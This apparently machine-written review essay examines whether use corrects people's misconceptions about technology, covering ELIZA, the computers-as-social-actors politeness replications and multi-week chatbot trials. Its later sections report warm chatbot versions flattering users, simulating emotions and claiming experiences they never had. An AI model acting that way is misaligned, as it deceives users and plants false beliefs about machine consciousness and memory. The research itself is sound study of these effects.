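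Companies have little reason to correct this misconception. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission suggested the title "information practice statement", but it did not catch on. Turow, Hennessy and Draper suspect that companies preferred "privacy policy" because it was ambiguous, though they offer no evidence of intent. They cite experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein in which people disclosed more when they felt in control of their information. A company that wants data therefore benefits from a reassuring label, whatever the reason for choosing it. Besides teaching people about such labels, Turow, Hennessy and Draper propose allowing only sites that don't share data without permission to use the term "privacy policy". Other sites would have to call the document something like "what we do with your information".

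Google has a similar interest in search advertising. BizReport's *51% of Brits can not spot ads in search results* quotes a critic who argued that a change to Google's advertising label confused users, brought in more clicks and so raised the company's revenue, though this is an opponent's account of the motive. Google does label its paid links, and a user who looks for the word "Sponsored" will find it. But the company earns nothing extra by making the label more noticeable, and users have to learn the new label after every redesign.

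People more often avoid online errors that have visible consequences. Ofcom shows respondents a fake e-mail from a parcel company and asks what they would do. In 2025, 82 percent chose a safe response, such as deleting it, while about half passed the search test in the same survey. The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in difficulty. People who fall for such an e-mail can lose money and find out why, and their friends hear about it. Visible consequences do not guarantee steady progress, however, as the safe share fell from 88 percent in 2022 to 82 percent in 2025.

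Everyday use can supply false evidence for a misconception. In the 2022 American survey, 44 percent accepted the statement that some social media platforms switch on people's phones to listen to their conversations and sell them advertisements. Only 16 percent rejected it, which the researchers scored as the right answer. A user who talks about a holiday and then sees an advertisement for flights has apparent evidence that her phone was listening. The advertiser could have chosen her because of her searches, location or age, but she cannot see those reasons. More time on the phone gives her more of these coincidences, and she is unlikely to remember the many conversations that no advertisement followed.

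A misconception is more likely to fade when something on the screen contradicts it. In the same survey, only 5 percent thought that a website could not collect information about unregistered visitors, and 71 percent knew that it could. Many sites now ask visitors to accept cookies before they have typed anything, which makes the misconception hard to keep. A single survey cannot show how common the misconception was before those requests appeared.

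The misconception about privacy policies weakened most clearly between 2015 and 2022. In those years California began to require online marketers to post a link reading "Do Not Sell My Information", and Apple began to make apps ask before tracking people across other apps. Anyone who reads the link learns that sites sell information. No survey asked respondents whether they had seen such notices, and news coverage of data scandals may have done as much to correct the misconception. If the notices did help, people learned from wording that a legislature or phone maker required, after twenty years of browsing without it had left most of them believing the opposite.

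## Experiments on whether people treat computers as people

Surveys record what people say, so researchers who study automatic social responses to machines have to watch how people behave. The most famous observation of this kind was of a secretary in the 1960s.

### ELIZA

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a program of that name that held typed conversations by rearranging its users' own words. It searched each sentence for a keyword, compared the sentence with patterns attached to that word, and put pieces of the sentence into a stock reply. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here," the program replied "your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it printed a remark that would suit almost any conversation or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

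DOCTOR, the best-known set of rules for ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, explained that a psychiatrist can appear to know nothing about the world without looking foolish. A patient who mentions a boat ride and is asked about boats assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, every reply except the last depended only on the sentence just before it, so readers who found it coherent had supplied the coherence themselves.

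Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and, he wrote, of course knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In 1967 he told this story to show how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he told it as a warning, writing that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

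The story supports neither conclusion very well. She asked her boss to leave the room, and someone writing a diary might do the same without believing that the diary understands. Her request shows that she meant to type something private, but not what she thought the machine would do with it.

Berry and Ciston (2024) searched MIT's archives for the identity of Weizenbaum's secretary. They found that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in ELIZA's sample conversation, and that the conversation changed between versions. The young lady hopes to get along with her father in a record from March 1965, but with her mother in the published text. Weizenbaum may have combined several conversations. Berry and Ciston at first wondered whether the two women were composites or a running joke at MIT, but by August 2024 they believed they knew the secretary's name.

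Weizenbaum's instructions to other users are a further reason for caution. He told people trying DOCTOR for the first time to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never leave that role. Much of what looks like confiding in ELIZA was therefore people doing as he had asked, which is close to playing along, one of the attitudes on Peters's list.

There is better evidence that ELIZA gave some people false beliefs. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, who became "instant converts" and urged him to develop it for their work. Their training in psychiatry had not taught them that the program produced its replies by matching keywords.

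Weizenbaum thought that a speaker excuses a partner's odd replies, much as Gershman describes, until the excuses contradict one another and the speaker gives up their flattering image of the partner. ELIZA's replies quickly got worse when users stopped behaving like patients, so a curious user could have found its limits within an afternoon.

### Old brains

Reeves and Nass expected people's social responses to machines to last, because they thought these responses do not depend on an illusion. For nearly all of the 200,000 years of human existence, anything that behaved socially was a person, and anything that seemed to approach really was approaching, so people were right to react without checking. They argued that modern media set off the same reactions in brains that have had no time to adapt.

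They illustrate this with a story about a U.S. congressional hearing on television violence. The entertainer Shari Lewis brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, who made a statement. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and nobody in the room laughed right away. The senator surely knew how puppets work, but he treated this one as a witness while he was thinking about something else.

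They thought people could override such reactions, as a frightened cinema-goer does by repeating that it is only a movie. But this takes effort and tends to fail when people are tired or busy, so they thought experience would not remove the reactions.

The "computers are social actors" experiments tested whether people treat computers as people. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes the method. A researcher takes a finding about how people treat other people, replaces one of the people with a computer, repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, and checks whether the finding still holds.

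### The politeness experiment

One such finding is that people soften their opinions when speaking to the person concerned. If Reeves or Nass telephoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say that it was fine, but might be less kind to another caller. Nass's team tested whether people would do the same for a computer. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two versions of the experiment, and Heyselaar followed the team's published scripts when repeating it.

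In the first stage, the computer acted as a tutor, displaying twenty facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Participants rated how much they knew about each. To make them feel they were interacting with the computer rather than just reading, the researchers told them it was choosing from a thousand facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same twenty facts in the same order.

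The computer then gave a multiple-choice test of twelve questions, one of which asked how many Americans marry their date from the high-school prom. Participants wrongly believed that each question had a correct answer. In the scoring stage the computer told all of them that they had got the same eight questions right. It also praised itself with statements such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that a favourable opinion of the computer would be the polite one.

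Finally, participants rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair", from 1 to 9. One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in the next room, and a third with pencil and paper. The researchers had removed almost everything that might suggest a person: the computer had no face or voice in this version, and it never used "I" or mentioned feelings. All the groups had the same lesson, so any difference in their ratings had to come from where or how they gave the ratings.

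In the original study, with ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The students who answered on the same computer also agreed more closely, with answers to an adjective typically varying by 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Politeness should produce this pattern, because people's complaints vary more than their polite approval does.

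When researchers explained the purpose of these experiments, participants strongly denied that they would ever respond socially to a computer, so they probably did not sincerely believe the computer had feelings.

### The same experiment in 2022

Heyselaar ran the experiment with 132 students at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 whether students answered on the same computer or the other one, and the answers varied about equally in the two groups (2.2 and 2.1 points).

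The replication found no difference, but with its sample size it could have missed a politeness effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread. It does rule out an effect close to the 1994 difference, which was about one and a half standard deviations.

Heyselaar attributes the change to computers no longer being new, but that was not the only difference between the two experiments.

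The original result may have overstated the politeness effect. With ten people in each group, the usual statistical test counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds about 0.94 standard deviations. A typical effect in social psychology is less than half that size. If the real politeness effect were typical, an experiment with groups of ten would detect it only about one time in seven, and any effect it detected would appear at least twice as large as it really was. But chance doesn't easily explain the result, because Nass's team reported the effect in both versions of the experiment, one with a speaking computer and one with text alone. If the effect were typical, two such successes in a row would happen only about one time in fifty, unless other attempts had failed and gone unpublished.

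The hardware also differed, because Heyselaar could not obtain the original model and used a modern office computer with a 24-inch screen. The difference is a weak objection to the replication, at least for anyone who accepts the media equation, since Reeves and Nass claimed that even very simple media trigger social responses.

Heyselaar suggests that, because people now tend to assume that computers share information, the students in the next room may have thought the first computer would have access to their answers. They could then have been polite on both machines. The figures fit this explanation well. Both groups in 2022 gave nearly the same average as the polite group in 1994, far above the franker group's 4.5, and their answers varied about as little as the polite group's did. The match may be a coincidence, because Dutch and Californian students could have different opinions of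 a tutor that teaches American dating habits.

The group that answered on paper would have helped here, since a computer has no access to a sheet of paper. Ratings on paper should have been lower if the students were polite to both computers, and about the same if they were polite to neither. Heyselaar left this group out because paper differs from a screen in other ways, which is true, but without it the experiment cannot show whether the students had stopped being polite to computers or had extended their politeness to the whole network.

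### Phones, websites and robots

If people are polite only to new technology, the politeness effect should reappear when researchers repeat the experiment with a newer device. In its entry for Nass and colleagues, the FORRT atlas of replications lists one such attempt, a robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. Leichtmann and Nitsch also reviewed earlier attempts by Hoffmann and colleagues with a life-sized virtual character, by Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula with computers and websites, and by Carolus and colleagues with smartphones.

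| Researchers | What people rated | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | A desktop computer | 30 | Much higher ratings on the same computer than on another computer or on paper |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | A virtual character | 63 | Higher ratings for competence when the character asked, but not for three other qualities |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | A computer and a website | 72 | No effect of changing the computer, a moderate effect of changing the website |
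| Carolus and colleagues | A smartphone | 108 | Equal ratings on that phone and on another one, lower ratings on the participant's own phone |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | A robot | 107 | No significant differences |
| Heyselaar | A desktop computer | 132 | No difference |

The later studies found smaller effects, and only in some comparisons, which differed from study to study. A real effect that varies with the situation could produce this pattern. Chance could also produce it if there is no effect, since a study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by luck in at least one of them.

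Leichtmann and Nitsch's experiment is the most useful for judging Heyselaar's explanation, because few people have ever talked to a robot. Students at a German military university spent about a minute and a half talking about colours with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose speech was controlled by an operator in another room. Pepper, a smaller robot or a tablet then asked them for their opinion of Pepper. On a scale from 1 to 5, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the smaller robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. If the students had been polite to Pepper, the tablet's figure should have been the lowest.

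Only five of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before. If novelty alone made people polite to a machine, these students should have been polite. However, they rated the conversation above 4 out of 5 however the researchers collected the ratings, so they had little criticism to soften. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 people to find an effect of the size usual in social psychology.

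*How human are our machines?* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, reports two more tests that did not find people treating robots as people. People who regarded a robot as a teammate felt no more attached to the team than people who did not. People whom a robot had helped did not help it in return, even when the robot had a face.

Heyselaar supports the novelty explanation with earlier experiments. People responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It is unclear why text chatbots would have counted as old in 2003, or why robots would have counted as new in 2016 but old five years later. Unless researchers measure beforehand how new a device seems to participants, they can explain either result by calling the device new or old afterward.

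People still respond somewhat to chatbots that write in a friendly style. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeats most of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, in which people exchanged messages with a company's chatbot. Personal, informal wording again gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there, which improved their opinion of the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the wording had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Seven years of using chatbots may have weakened the response, but repeated experiments often find smaller effects even when society hasn't changed, for the same reason that the first politeness result may have been too large.

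Whether people think they are dealing with a machine also affects how they respond, which counts against the claim that social responses are wholly automatic. In 2003 Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a typed conversation with a partner whose replies came from a script, telling some that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a person in the next room. According to Johnson and Gardner's summary, both groups made some effort to build a relationship, but those who believed their partner was human made significantly more. Both groups received the same scripted replies, so the difference came from what they believed.

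### Older and younger users

If the politeness effect has faded, the cause could be either personal use of computers or growing up with them. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. It attributes the difference to familiarity and to people becoming less sensitive to social cues from computers.

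The older group's result makes it less likely that the original finding was due to chance in small samples. It also counts against the idea that personal use makes people stop being polite to computers. People in their late forties have usually used computers for longer than people in their twenties, so if use had that effect, the older group should have stopped first.

The pattern fits upbringing better. People aged 43 to 51 learned how to deal with machines before software routinely greeted and congratulated its users, while a 20-year-old has ignored such messages since childhood. But age itself could be the cause, because older people may simply give kinder ratings to everything they are asked about in person. They may also be less inclined to assume that two computers share information, which would preserve the gap between the machines even without politeness. The age band is also narrow,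 and the result needs confirming in a new sample.

### Experience that increased the response

In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people received sincere praise, insincere praise or plain feedback from a computer during a shared task. People responded more positively to the insincere praise than to plain feedback. When Johnson, Gardner and Wiles studied flattery in 2004, only participants with a lot of computer experience responded this way, the opposite of what most people would expect from familiarity. These participants tended to believe the computer's compliments, felt better after receiving them and judged its performance more favourably.

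Johnson and Gardner attribute this to mindlessness, a state in which people follow a few cues in a situation and overlook the rest. People pay less attention to a task they have done many times. An experienced user may therefore react to a computer's compliment as if a person had given it, while a beginner, who is paying closer attention, remembers that it comes from a machine. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected the opposite, that experienced people would be the ones who treated a computer as a tool.

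Their 2007 article reports a test of the idea on sixty students. Some worked alone, some joined a red or blue team of people, and some joined a team that also included the computers, which had cards and screen borders in the team's colour. Each student rated how well six words described a passage from a novel and ranked twelve items by usefulness for surviving in a desert. The computer then displayed its own answers, which always differed from the student's by a fixed amount, and the student could revise their own.

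Across all sixty students, being in a team made no significant difference. Johnson and Gardner then split off the 28 students who rated their own computer experience above 6 on a nine-point scale from the 32 who rated it at 6 or lower. The less experienced students still showed no significant effect. The experienced ones enjoyed both tasks more in either kind of team than alone. But they thought less of the computer's information when it was a teammate, as Johnson and Gardner (2005) had already reported in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*. They rated the information's quality at 4.6, compared with 6.1 among those working alone and 5.8 among those in all-human teams. They also ended up further from the computer's suggestions.

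Johnson and Gardner had predicted that teammates would trust the computer more. They found the opposite but interpreted it as an equally social response, because human groups sometimes turn on a member who lets them down, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. If both warmth and coldness toward a computer teammate count as treating it like a person, few results could be evidence against the idea that people treat computers as people.

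The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that students found the idea of a computer teammate ridiculous and rebelled. They rejected it because only the experienced students reacted. But people who know computers well may be the most likely to find the idea ridiculous.

The statistics do not establish a difference between the experienced and less experienced students either. Johnson and Gardner tested the two groups separately, and a significant result in one but not the other does not show that the groups differ. The 28 experienced students were spread over three conditions, so each average came from about nine people. Many of the less experienced students were not novices, since they had rated their experience at the middle of the scale or above.

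Heyselaar's result is hard to reconcile with the mindlessness explanation. Her students had used computers since childhood, so if long practice made people respond to a computer without thinking, they should have been at least as polite as the students of 1994. The theory that people form separate habits for machines may reconcile the findings. An experienced user in 2004 had practised typing and searching but had no particular habits for a computer that paid compliments, while a student in 2022 had met many such programs. None of these experiments measured habits, so this remains a guess.

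### An unchanged device

Heyselaar deliberately kept the tutor as it was in the 1990s, with plain text that referred to the tutor as "this computer" and praised it in the original words. This was the right way to test whether time and experience affect the response, and the result shows that people's reactions to an unchanged device can disappear from one generation to the next.

She concludes more broadly that chatbots, robot tutors and virtual therapists may no longer be viable within a single generation, because users will stop treating them as social. That would follow if those products stayed as they are. The students of 2022 used a tutor that did not reflect the previous thirty years of progress. Chatbot makers keep adding to their products while users gain experience with them, and a voice is a social cue that the text tutor lacked.

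In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78 a simulated language model that answered either in text or in text and speech. The youngest generation, aged 18 to 26, consistently rated it less humanlike, less lifelike and less conscious than older participants did, and trusted it less. This agrees with the preprint on generations, but not with the studies that Dreksler and colleagues cite, in which younger adults anthropomorphised more readily.

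Adding speech raised ratings of humanlikeness and accuracy consistently across generations, and Cohn and colleagues found no sign that the youngest adults were less affected. Changing "The system" to "I" made no consistent difference, so cues do not always work as designers intend. On these figures, a generation can start out more sceptical and still respond to a new cue as much as its parents do.

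The same person can also find a computer warm and be sceptical of it. *When Flattery Backfires* describes an online experiment in which 167 people received product recommendations from a company's AI agent. Flattery made the agent seem warmer but less authentic. The participants had evidently learned to be sceptical of compliments from companies, but the compliments still worked on them to some extent.

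Students in 2050 may rate a chatbot from 2026 as evenly as Heyselaar's students rated the tutor from 1994. That would be weak evidence of how they treat the chatbots of their own time, which may have faces, voices and years of conversation with each student.

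## Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks

The politeness experiments tested each student only once. Measuring the effects of repeated use requires a trial in which the same people talk to the same chatbot many times and answer the same questions along the way. Researchers have run several such trials, most lasting three to five weeks. Nearly all measured how people felt about the chatbot. Fewer measured what people believed about it, and fewer still did so more than once.

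### Three weeks with Mitsuku

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, communication researchers at Tilburg University, published a much-cited early trial in 2021, apparently the three-week study that Heyselaar mentions. They asked 118 people, mostly students, to get acquainted with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for social chatbots four times. Mitsuku matched what people typed to patterns its author had written, much like ELIZA. Each person had seven five-minute conversations with it and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Ratings fell from one conversation to the next, and feelings of friendship stayed low.

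The two researchers explained the decline in an interview with van Zundert (2019), *Interview on chatbots*. At first, people were surprised and amused that they could hold a conversation with a machine. Then the chatbot began to repeat itself. It remembered almost nothing of earlier chats, some of its replies made no sense, and it kept telling people that it was a robot.

These people learned something true about Mitsuku from thirty-five minutes of conversation, because its failures were easy to see. Chatbots that run on language models seldom fail in the same ways, so the result is a poor guide to them. Croes and Antheunis said they would like to repeat the experiment in a few years, once the technology had improved.

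Not every early study found a decline. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 users of the companion chatbot Replika with interviews over twelve weeks and found that their relationships with it formed gradually, helped by the variety of activities Replika offered. Replika was more capable than Mitsuku, but the participants also differed. Croes and Antheunis had recruited students for an experiment, whereas the Replika users had sought out a companion, and anyone who got bored with it in the first days was less likely to be interviewed.

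### Novelty with robots

Researchers who work with robots expect early enthusiasm to fade. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines long-term interaction as contact that continues after the novelty effect wears off, and notes that this may happen after the first few meetings. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023) describes a six-week study of a robot barista, which its researchers ran partly because most experiments end while people are still excited.

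People can lose interest in a technology without changing their beliefs about it. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people who had been sitting to get up and move during a break. By the second session, fewer of them stood up at once and fewer stayed active until the break ended. The researchers suggest that people had satisfied their curiosity, had noticed that the robot did not react to what they did, or felt less obliged to be polite to a machine they knew. Only the second explanation would mean that one session had corrected a false belief about the robot, and the drop in obedience would look the same in all three cases.

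Children's responses to robots over time have varied. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites work by Salter and colleagues, in which pupils grew bored with robots in their schools, and by Kozima and colleagues, in which long contact with a robot brought out helpful behavior in preschool children. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that adults who used an exercise-coaching chatbot for several weeks came to see it slightly more favorably, whether or not the researchers had made it empathetic.

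Most of this work provides little evidence on whether misconceptions fade with familiarity. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that studies in public places usually combine the reactions of many passers-by instead of following the same person, and that much of the research predates language models.

### Five versions of one model

A far larger trial tested modern chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning things a chatbot does that build a bond with its user, such as using humour, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through something, and showing personal interest. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI systems.

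They used a single language model, Llama 3.1 in its version with 70 billion weights, which its developer Meta lets anyone download. As such a model processes text, each of its layers turns the output of the previous layer into new lists of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far. Kirk and colleagues made one further list of the same length, a steering vector, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

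steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

They set the multiplier λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model was unchanged from Meta's release. Positive values made it sound warmer and more eager for a relationship, and negative values made it sound colder and more formal.

To find the vector, the researchers had three language models write thousands of conversations, each with two alternative replies, one that tried to build a relationship and one that kept its distance. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-building replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable.

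The researchers steered the model instead of giving it a personality through written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. They tested this with simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through the conversation, for example to talk like a close friend. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models with written instructions shifted by about four points, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

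The vector also changed how readily the model agreed with people. In the researchers' tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warm versions probably still flattered people more than its cold ones, so warmth may not be the only cause of the differences between them.

In the spring of 2025, researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The group was chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model had a record of their earlier conversations. Of the 2,028, 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions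 about a month later.

The people in the trial were already familiar with chatbots. A third of the daily group had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT.

The table compares the average for the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the average for the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

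| What people rated | Warm versions minus cold versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points on average | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, slightly faster for warm ones |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points | No significant change after the first week |
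| How conscious AI assistants seem | 11.0 points | Asked only at the end |
| Whether AI assistants are conscious | 4.9 points | Asked only at the end |

### What wore off

A novelty effect, with people growing bored of the warm versions, explains only about half of the narrowing gap in engagingness between the warm and cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People who had tired of daily conversations with a computer would have rated both lower. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between versions and stayed stable all month.

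Feeling understood is closer to a misconception. Every Friday, people rated statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me" and said whether the chatbot seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings. The average fell by 1.7 points a week across all five versions. The trial tracked no other belief about the chatbot's mental capacities from week to week, and this one weakened, as the learning account predicts.

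The decline was small, though. At the rates Kirk and colleagues report, the gap between the warm and cold versions narrowed by only about two points between the first week and the last, leaving roughly nine. A lower rating is also ambiguous, because a user may have realised that the model understands nobody in the way a friend does, or merely decided that it understood them badly.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. Over the month, they reported more sadness at the end of each week's conversations, mainly because of a rise in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, and 44 percent spent extra, unpaid time doing so. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of the group that had only one conversation, which implies that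 roughly 28 percent of that group did.

Saying goodbye to a program is an automatic social response, like thanking it, and is weak evidence of what a person believes. But goodbyes became more common with use, whereas the theory that people treat only new machines socially predicts that they would become rarer. For 23 percent of people in the daily group, sadness at parting grew while liking for the chatbot declined. A researcher who tracked only liking would have thought these people were becoming less attached to the chatbot.

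### What lasted

On average, people in every condition rated their chatbot closer to a tool than to a friend. Those with a warm version rated it much closer to a friend than the others did. They had formed this view by the first weekly survey, and three more weeks of conversation did not significantly change it. The ratings might have stayed steady because people understood that the same model wrote every reply, and so learned most from the early ones. But people may also have settled on a first impression and stopped thinking about it.

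People also use "friend" loosely for chatbots, so the questions about consciousness are better evidence of explicit belief. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem when people interact with them and, separately, whether they are conscious. The second measure averaged answers to five questions, including whether AI can feel emotions, whether assistants know that they exist and whether an insult upsets them. The two measures were only weakly related, with correlations of about 0.3. Many people evidently thought that AI assistants seemed somewhat conscious without believing that they were.

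People's beliefs changed less than their impressions, with a gap of 4.9 points for beliefs and 11.0 for impressions. Most people still thought at the end that AI is not conscious, but twenty short conversations with one chatbot had affected what people believed about AI assistants in general.

Engagement, attachment and the sense of having a friend all peaked at λ = 0.5, but belief that the chatbot was conscious kept rising with λ. People reacted against the warmest version, a reaction the researchers compare to the discomfort that almost-human robots cause. People can evidently find a chatbot's emotional displays excessive and still be influenced by them.

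The warm versions also gave people false evidence by simulating emotions and claiming experiences that no language model has had. Someone who reads such remarks for a month and comes to think that AI may feel something has based that belief partly on the chatbot's own output. More use does not correct that belief, because each conversation adds more false evidence.

### Belief with no starting point

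The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end of the study, so these figures do not show that a month of chatbot use made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious. The 4.9-point gap is between people who used warm versions and people who used cold ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief averaged 20 points on the first day. The warm versions could have raised it to 25 while the cold ones left it at 20, or the cold versions could have lowered it to 15 while the warm ones left it at 20. Or everyone could have learned something from a month of use, lowering belief to 15 with a warm version and to 10 with a cold one. The final gap would be five points in every case, even though use would have strengthened belief in the first and weakened it in the last.

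Belief rose fairly evenly with λ, so people who used the ordinary version of the model (λ = 0) probably ended up somewhere in the middle. This compares them only with users of other chatbots and does not show what they would have believed without one.

The group that had one conversation is a closer substitute for people who did not use the chatbot. In that group, belief differed by only 0.9 points between the warm and cold versions, a gap that chance could easily produce. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI systems as a whole.

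That is plausible, but the daily group answered on the day of their last conversation, and the others answered about a month after their only one. A single conversation with a warm chatbot could have shifted people's beliefs for a day or a week, and the effect could have faded before they answered. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. They drew both groups from the same pool but recruited them for separate studies, and people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session.

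### Memory, real and imagined

Half of the people in the daily group talked to a chatbot that had a record of their earlier conversations. After each session, a second language model, GPT-4o, summarised what the person had said about their life, preferences and feelings, any advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had claimed about itself. The system added these summaries to the chatbot's standing instructions, so it could, for example, bring up a job interview the person had been worried about. For everyone else, the chatbot started each day with no record of earlier conversations.

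Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, although Mitsuku's forgetfulness had disappointed people. Memory did move people 3.0 points toward seeing the chatbot as a friend, and it raised their ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.5 points. Both effects are much smaller than those of the model's manner.

Participants were asked each week whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations. Those whose chatbot had a record of them gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100. Those whose chatbot had none averaged 33.0, although the correct answer was zero. Among people without the memory feature, the warm versions also seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones.

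Users can easily check whether a chatbot remembers an earlier conversation, so use should quickly correct this functional misconception. It probably did to some extent, since the two groups gave very different answers. But a friendly manner apparently led some users to think that a chatbot without memory remembered them. A chatbot that asks warmly how somebody is getting on may seem to remember that they had a problem, and a user with that impression won't check. Some people may also have given a middling answer because they weren't sure, not because they thought the chatbot remembered them.

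### A plain chatbot beside a companion

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They then had 110 of these users talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks, and asked about their beliefs each week. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 with a brief instruction to be a companion, listen and keep its answers short. It had no name or personality of its own, but it could draw on its earlier conversations with the same person.

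The participants rated their own companions beforehand, then rated the plain chatbot on the same scale after every session. The table shows how many points higher they rated their own companions.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Likeness to a human | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Capacity to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
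| Friend-like bond | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the first week, people judged the plain chatbot to be about as intelligent as their companion and almost as human. Hwang and colleagues think people carried over expectations from their companion. In the second week the plain chatbot disappointed them, and the gap between the two widened on 16 of the 22 measures. After that, it narrowed on most of them. A study that stopped after two sessions would have reported a novelty effect, and one that compared the second week with the fourth would have reported growing anthropomorphism.

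Hwang and colleagues fitted a parabola to each measure and forecast that most of the gaps would close after two to four more sessions. That forecast is weak because a parabola that has reversed direction must continue that way, whether or not the users' responses would have.

Dropout may also explain part of the recovery. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained in the fourth week. If people disappointed by the plain chatbot were more likely to drop out, the average would have risen without anybody changing their mind.

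The rating of capacity to feel is the most useful one here, because crediting a chatbot with fear, pain or pleasure comes closest to overattribution. People rated their own companion only once, before the sessions, so a change in the gap between its rating and the plain chatbot's mainly reflects a change in how they saw the plain chatbot. The gap hardly changed. After four conversations, people credited the plain chatbot with about as much feeling as they had after one, and with clearly less than they credited to their companion.

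This is one of the few repeated measurements of such a belief, and the belief changed little with use. But the participants had only four short sessions, and all of them were companion users who had already formed a view of what chatbots are. They had no reason to abandon that view after trying a plain chatbot at an experimenter's request.

### Replika against word games

Unlike the Kirk trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group that used no chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 completed the trial. Participants sent screenshots to prove they had done their daily task. They did the task an average of 6.6 days a week.

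On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how humanlike the chatbot or the games were, including whether they could feel pain or love, were conscious of themselves, and seemed dead or alive. This is a nearly ideal way to measure whether use changes belief. But Guingrich and Graziano were studying effects on people's social lives, and they report how the scores were related to other answers, not whether the average rose or fell. They have published their data, so the change could be calculated.

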